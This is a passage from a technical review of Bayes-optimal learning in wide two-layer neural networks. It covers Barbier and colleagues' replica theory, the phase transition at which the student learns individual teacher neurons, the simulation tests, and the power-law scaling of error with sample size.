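where θ* is the weight vector of the equivalent linear teacher and S₂ = (1/√k) Σ_j v_j w_j w_jᵀ. The vector θ* has d unknowns, so n ∝ d² samples determine it completely. The matrix S₂ has about d²/2 unknowns and can be partly learned, as in the quadratic network. The cubic term involves about d³/6 coefficients, which is far too many to learn one by one. A student can learn it only by finding the weights w_j that generate all these coefficients.

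The table splits the variance of the output into these parts, for output weights v_j with mean zero and mean square one.

| Activation | Linear part | Quadratic part | Cubic and higher | Excess error after learning the linear part | Excess error after learning the quadratic part too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, minus its mean | 0.250 | 0.080 | 0.011 | 0.091 | 0.011 |
| tanh(2u) | 0.532 | 0 | 0.103 | 0.103 | 0.103 |

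A ReLU student can therefore remove most of its remaining error without finding any teacher neuron, whereas a tanh student does not improve beyond the linear part until it finds one.

### Gaussian outputs without a linear model

*Statistical physics of deep learning* by Barbier and colleagues gives a replica theory for general activations. Its main assumption is that, for a fresh input x and large d, the outputs of the teacher and of any fixed number of networks drawn from the posterior are jointly Gaussian, with the same covariance K for every pair.

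The covariance is a double sum over neurons. Let Ω_ij = w_i·w′_j/d be the overlap between neuron i of one network and neuron j of the other. Then

K = Σ_ℓ (c_ℓ²/ℓ!) · (1/k) Σ_ij v_i v_j Ω_ij^ℓ.

Barbier and colleagues assume that each student neuron can align with at most one teacher neuron, and they number the neurons so that partners share an index. All other overlaps are of order 1/√d. With d = k = 1,000 they are about 0.03, and there are almost a million of them. Their squares still add up to a contribution of order one, but their cubes contribute at most about 0.05, and this vanishes as d grows. For ℓ ≥ 3, only the partners count, which leaves

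K = c₁² + (c₂²/2)·R₂ + E_v[v² g(Q(v))], with g(q) = Σ_{ℓ≥3} c_ℓ² q^ℓ/ℓ!.

The two order parameters, the quantities that determine the error, are

- R₂, the overlap between the S₂ matrices of teacher and student, and
- Q(v), the overlap between a teacher neuron with output weight v and its partner in the student.

The excess error is the variance of the output minus K.

Under the usual Gaussian equivalence, the outputs are also Gaussian, but their covariances are those of a model linear in x. For example, the reduction to a linear teacher keeps only the c₁² term and treats the rest as noise that no student can predict. Here, the nonlinear terms of K grow as the student learns, so no fixed linear model with noise gives the same error. Cui and colleagues had attributed the linear model's failure at n ∝ d² to non-Gaussian outputs. Barbier and colleagues argue that the outputs remain Gaussian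 and that the linear model fails because its covariances are wrong.

### The matrix integral

The replica calculation also requires counting the weight settings that produce given values of R₂ and Q(v). The usual Gaussian integrals make this straightforward for Q(v), which is quadratic in the weights, but they don't apply to R₂, which is quartic.

Barbier and colleagues change variables from the weights to the matrices S₂. They replace the true distribution of these matrices by that of matrices built from Gaussian weights, with an added coupling between copies that gives the right average overlap for each Q(v). The remaining step is an average over all rotations O of

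exp((d/2) Tr[OAOᵀB]),

where A and B are symmetric matrices. This is the Harish-Chandra–Itzykson–Zuber integral, which physicists use to study random matrices. Its large-d limit is usually intractable, but it has an explicit form when B is a noisy copy of A, as it is here.

For output weights with mean zero, the resulting free entropy, divided here by d² instead of n, is the extremum of

α₂Ψ(K) + (k/d)·E_v[ψ(Q̂(v)) − Q(v)Q̂(v)/2] + (1 − R₂)R̂₂/4 + ι(τ) − ι(τ + R̂₂).

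Ψ and ψ are the label and weight terms from the free entropy of a single-layer teacher, with K in place of q in Ψ. The function ι(r) is the mutual information between S₂ and the noisy matrix √r·S₂ + ξ, divided by d². Partly learning the neurons already reveals something about S₂, and τ, which depends on Q(v), is the signal strength at which the noisy matrix would reveal as much. The difference between the two ι terms therefore measures only what the student learns about S₂ beyond what the neurons reveal.

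The theory reached this form in stages. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) used one free entropy for students that had learned the teacher's neurons and another for those that had not, and compared the two to locate the transition. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) merged them into a single formula, presented as a tractable approximation.

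### Universal and specialised phases

The equations always have a solution with Q(v) = 0 for every v. This universal solution describes a student that learns the linear part and as much of S₂ as the data allow. The rest of the teacher's output acts as noise. Since Q(v) is zero, the distribution of the first-layer weights matters only through its mean and variance, and simulations with ±1 and Gaussian weights agree. In a specialised solution, Q(v) is positive for at least some neurons.

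A cubic activation gives a threshold we can work out by hand. Let σ(u) = (u³ − 3u)/√6, with Gaussian first-layer weights, all output weights equal to 1, and label noise of variance Δ = 0.1. There is no linear or quadratic part, so the matrix terms drop out and K = Q³. With s = n/(kd) samples per weight, the free entropy per weight, compared with its value at Q = 0, is

½·[ s·ln(1.1/(1.1 − Q³)) + Q + ln(1 − Q) ].

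The first term is the gain from predicting the labels better. The other two together are negative, because fewer weight vectors have a large overlap with the teacher's. For small Q their sum is close to −Q²/2, which outweighs the gain of about sQ³/1.1. A second peak appears at s ≈ 1.20 and becomes the higher of the two at s ≈ 1.28, where Q jumps from 0 to 0.86 and the excess error falls from 1 to 0.37. With d = 200 and k = 100, the jump occurs at about 25,600 samples.

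In this formula, Q = 0 remains a peak no matter how large s is. Message passing that starts with no information about the neurons would therefore stay at Q = 0 for any fixed ratio of samples to weights. By contrast, the hard phase of the ±1 perceptron ends at a finite α.

When the output weights v differ, the neurons with the largest |v| specialise first because they affect the labels most. For the activation tanh(2u) and output weights of ±3/√5 and ±1/√5, Barbier and colleagues found one transition for the larger weights and another, at α₂ ≈ 5, for the smaller ones. Gaussian output weights lead to an infinite sequence of transitions.

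### Tests against simulations

To test the Gaussian assumption, Barbier and colleagues trained ReLU networks with d = 300, k = 150 and α₂ = 3, or 270,000 samples. They drew the student's weights from the posterior by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that uses gradients to make long moves. On fresh inputs, the teacher's output and the part of the student's output uncorrelated with the teacher's both had the predicted Gaussian distributions. To check the joint distribution, they compared averages of exponentials of the two outputs with the theory and found an average deviation of 1.5%.

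They also compared learning curves at d = 200, k = 100 and Δ = 0.1, for ReLU and tanh(2u) and three distributions of output weights. Monte Carlo runs that started at the teacher's weights followed the specialised solution. A version of GAMP-RIE for general activations followed the universal solution. This algorithm tracks only the linear part and S₂, so it can't specialise. For tanh(2u), the universal error doesn't change with α₂, as expected from the table above.

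In a similar experiment with d = 150 and k = 75, the best random features student had a higher error than the Bayesian network, even though the student had about three times as many features as the network had weights.

The theory extends to correlated inputs when c₂ = 0. Barbier and colleagues tested this by shrinking MNIST digits to 12 × 12 pixels and labelling them with a random tanh network. A formula based on the covariance of the images matched the simulations except at small α₂. They suggest the mismatch arises because the theory ignores a few very large eigenvalues of the covariance.

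When the teacher has two hidden layers and tanh activations, the first layer specialises before the second or at the same time. Deep teachers are simpler to analyse with some activations that have no linear or quadratic part, and for these the theory predicts that all layers specialise at the same threshold. Deeper teachers need more samples per layer to reach this threshold.

### How long it takes to specialise

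Monte Carlo runs that start from the teacher's weights show that a good solution exists. Barbier and colleagues also started runs from random weights to see whether training can find that solution.

With output weights that take one or a few fixed values, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo quickly reached the error of the universal solution and then stalled. The time it took to leave this plateau grew exponentially with d, both for ReLU at α₂ = 3 and for tanh(2u) at α₂ = 2.5. With Gaussian output weights, the tests showed no clear evidence of this slowdown and were reported as inconclusive.

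The optimiser ADAM, a standard form of gradient descent with adaptive step sizes, also stalled. For ReLU with equal output weights, its error levelled off at twice the universal value, which is the error of a single posterior draw restricted to the universal solution. For tanh(2u), its error levelled off near the universal value, probably because the unspecialised tanh network only fits a linear function with noise, and a single well-chosen fit can match the Bayesian average on that task.

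Wider students partly close the gap for ReLU. The average of s independent draws has (s + 1)/s times the optimal error, so two draws give 1.5 times and five give 1.2 times. With a teacher of 100 neurons and d = 200, an ADAM student with 500 neurons performed like an average of five draws, as if it contained five separate students. No width tested reached the specialised solution's error in a reasonable time.

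These experiments cover a few algorithms with d at most a few hundred, so they can't rule out a fast algorithm that specialises. Barbier and colleagues conjecture that the universal solution's error is the lowest achievable in polynomial time for such targets.

### Where the theory may be inexact

For one hidden layer, Barbier and colleagues conjecture that their formula is exact if c₂ = 0, which holds for all odd activations, and they have a partial proof for a special case. When c₂ = 0, the formula does not depend on the matrix integral. When c₂ is not zero, replacing the distribution of S₂ may be an approximation.

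The quadratic activation allows a direct test of the replica formula, because the theorem of Xu and colleagues gives the right answer. With Gaussian weights, the neurons can't be identified, so Q should be zero. But for widths below about k = d, solving the replica equations numerically seems to give Q > 0. The free entropy is never off by more than about 1%, and it changes so little with Q that Barbier and colleagues can't tell whether the formula is wrong or the numerical integration is too inaccurate. At larger widths, they find Q = 0.

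When c₂ is not zero, a close match in free entropy or test error is therefore weak evidence that the theory correctly predicts where specialisation occurs. For ReLU, the terms that depend directly on Q(v) account for only about 3% of the output's variance.

### One neuron at a time

In *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, Nguyen and Barbier (2026) rederived the result for c₂ = 0 using a leave-one-out argument instead of replicas. The argument also covers teachers in which a few neurons dominate the output, which then need not be Gaussian.

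Write a_i = v_i/√k for the size of neuron i's contribution, with Σ a_i² = 1. Subtract from each label the student's average prediction for all the other neurons. What remains is

a_i σ(w_i·x/√d) + noise of variance Δ + ε,

where ε is the student's excess error. The student's uncertainty about the other neurons acts as extra label noise. Nguyen and Barbier assume that this noise is Gaussian and independent across samples, so neuron i is a single-layer teacher observed with a signal-to-noise ratio of

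λ_i = (n/d)·a_i²/(Δ + ε).

The overlap q_i of neuron i maximises λ_i g(q) + q + ln(1 − q), which is the free entropy curve of a single-layer teacher with very noisy labels. The equations for all the neurons are coupled through the single number ε = Σ_i a_i²(g(1) − g(q_i)).

For the cubic activation, g(q) = q³. The maximum stays at q = 0 until λ_i reaches 1.456, and then q_i jumps to 0.645. Every activation with c₂ = 0 has such a threshold, at its own value of λ_i.

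The coupling through ε explains why the equations can have two solutions when all neurons contribute equally. At 1.28 samples per weight and Δ = 0.1, λ is 1.16 if the student has learned nothing. This is below the threshold, and the state sustains itself. If the student has learned every neuron with overlap 0.86, the error is lower and λ is 2.7. This is above the threshold, and the state also sustains itself.

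When the contributions differ, the neurons cross the threshold one after another, and the error falls in a staircase. Suppose that a_i is proportional to 1/i, with k = 100, d = 200, Δ = 0.01 and the cubic activation. The tenth neuron has a₁₀² = 0.0061. Just before the student learns it, the unlearned neurons contribute 0.058 to the error and the nine learned ones about 0.038. The tenth neuron therefore needs

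n/d = 1.456 × (0.01 + 0.058 + 0.038)/0.0061 ≈ 25,

or about 5,000 samples. The hundredth neuron needs about 68,000, or 3.4 per weight.

### Power laws in the number of samples

In this example, each learned neuron adds about (Δ + ε)d/n to the error, which is the usual error from estimating d weights from n noisy labels. The same formula holds approximately for other activations with c₂ = 0. Each unlearned neuron adds a multiple of a_i². With k_c learned neurons, the excess error is therefore of order k_c·d/n plus the sum of a_i² over the unlearned neurons.

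Nguyen and Barbier apply this to contributions that follow a power law, a_i ∝ i^(−β) with β > ½. The threshold condition gives k_c ∝ (n/d)^(1/(2β)), and the two parts of the error are of the same order or the unlearned part is smaller. As a result,

- while the student is still finding neurons, the error falls as n^(1/(2β) − 1), and
- once it has found all k of them, at n of order k^(2β)·d, the error falls as 1/n.

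With β = 1, four times as much data halves the error in the first range and divides it by four afterwards.

When n is proportional to d², the distribution of contributions determines whether the error vanishes as the network grows.

| Output weights | Excess error | Learnable neurons |
|---|---|---|
| All of similar size | Constant | Proportional to d |
| Power law, β = 1 | Order d^(−1/2) | Order d^(1/2) |
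| Exponentially decaying | Order (ln d)/d | Order ln d |
| A fixed number of non-zero weights | Order 1/d | Constant |

Monte Carlo simulations at d = 200 and k = 100 agreed with the predicted errors and overlaps. They started with the k_c learnable neurons set to the teacher's values, though, so they don't test the predicted number of learnable neurons. The argument also relies on overlaps fluctuating little between posterior samples. Nguyen and Barbier prove part of this for equal output weights and assume the rest. For ReLU and other activations with c₂ ≠ 0, Barbier and colleagues argued in the Statistical mechanics paper that removing one variable at a time should not be exact, because the entries of S₂ remain correlated.

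The theory also suggests how wide a student should be. Nguyen and Barbier trained students with ADAM on a tanh(2u) teacher with β = 1, at two samples per teacher weight. A student narrower than the teacher had a lower test error than one of equal width, because the wider student's extra neurons fitted noise. Students with k_c neurons followed the predicted power laws, except that about 5% of the weakest neurons remained unlearned at large n. They conjecture that ADAM has the same kind of threshold as the Bayesian student, but at a higher signal-to-noise ratio.

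Adapting the replica formula extends the scaling laws to two hidden layers of widths k₁ and k₂, both proportional to d. The student learns nothing beyond the linear part until n is of order k₁d. After that, the error falls as k₁d/n whatever the output weights are, because every neuron in the first layer feeds into many neurons in the second.
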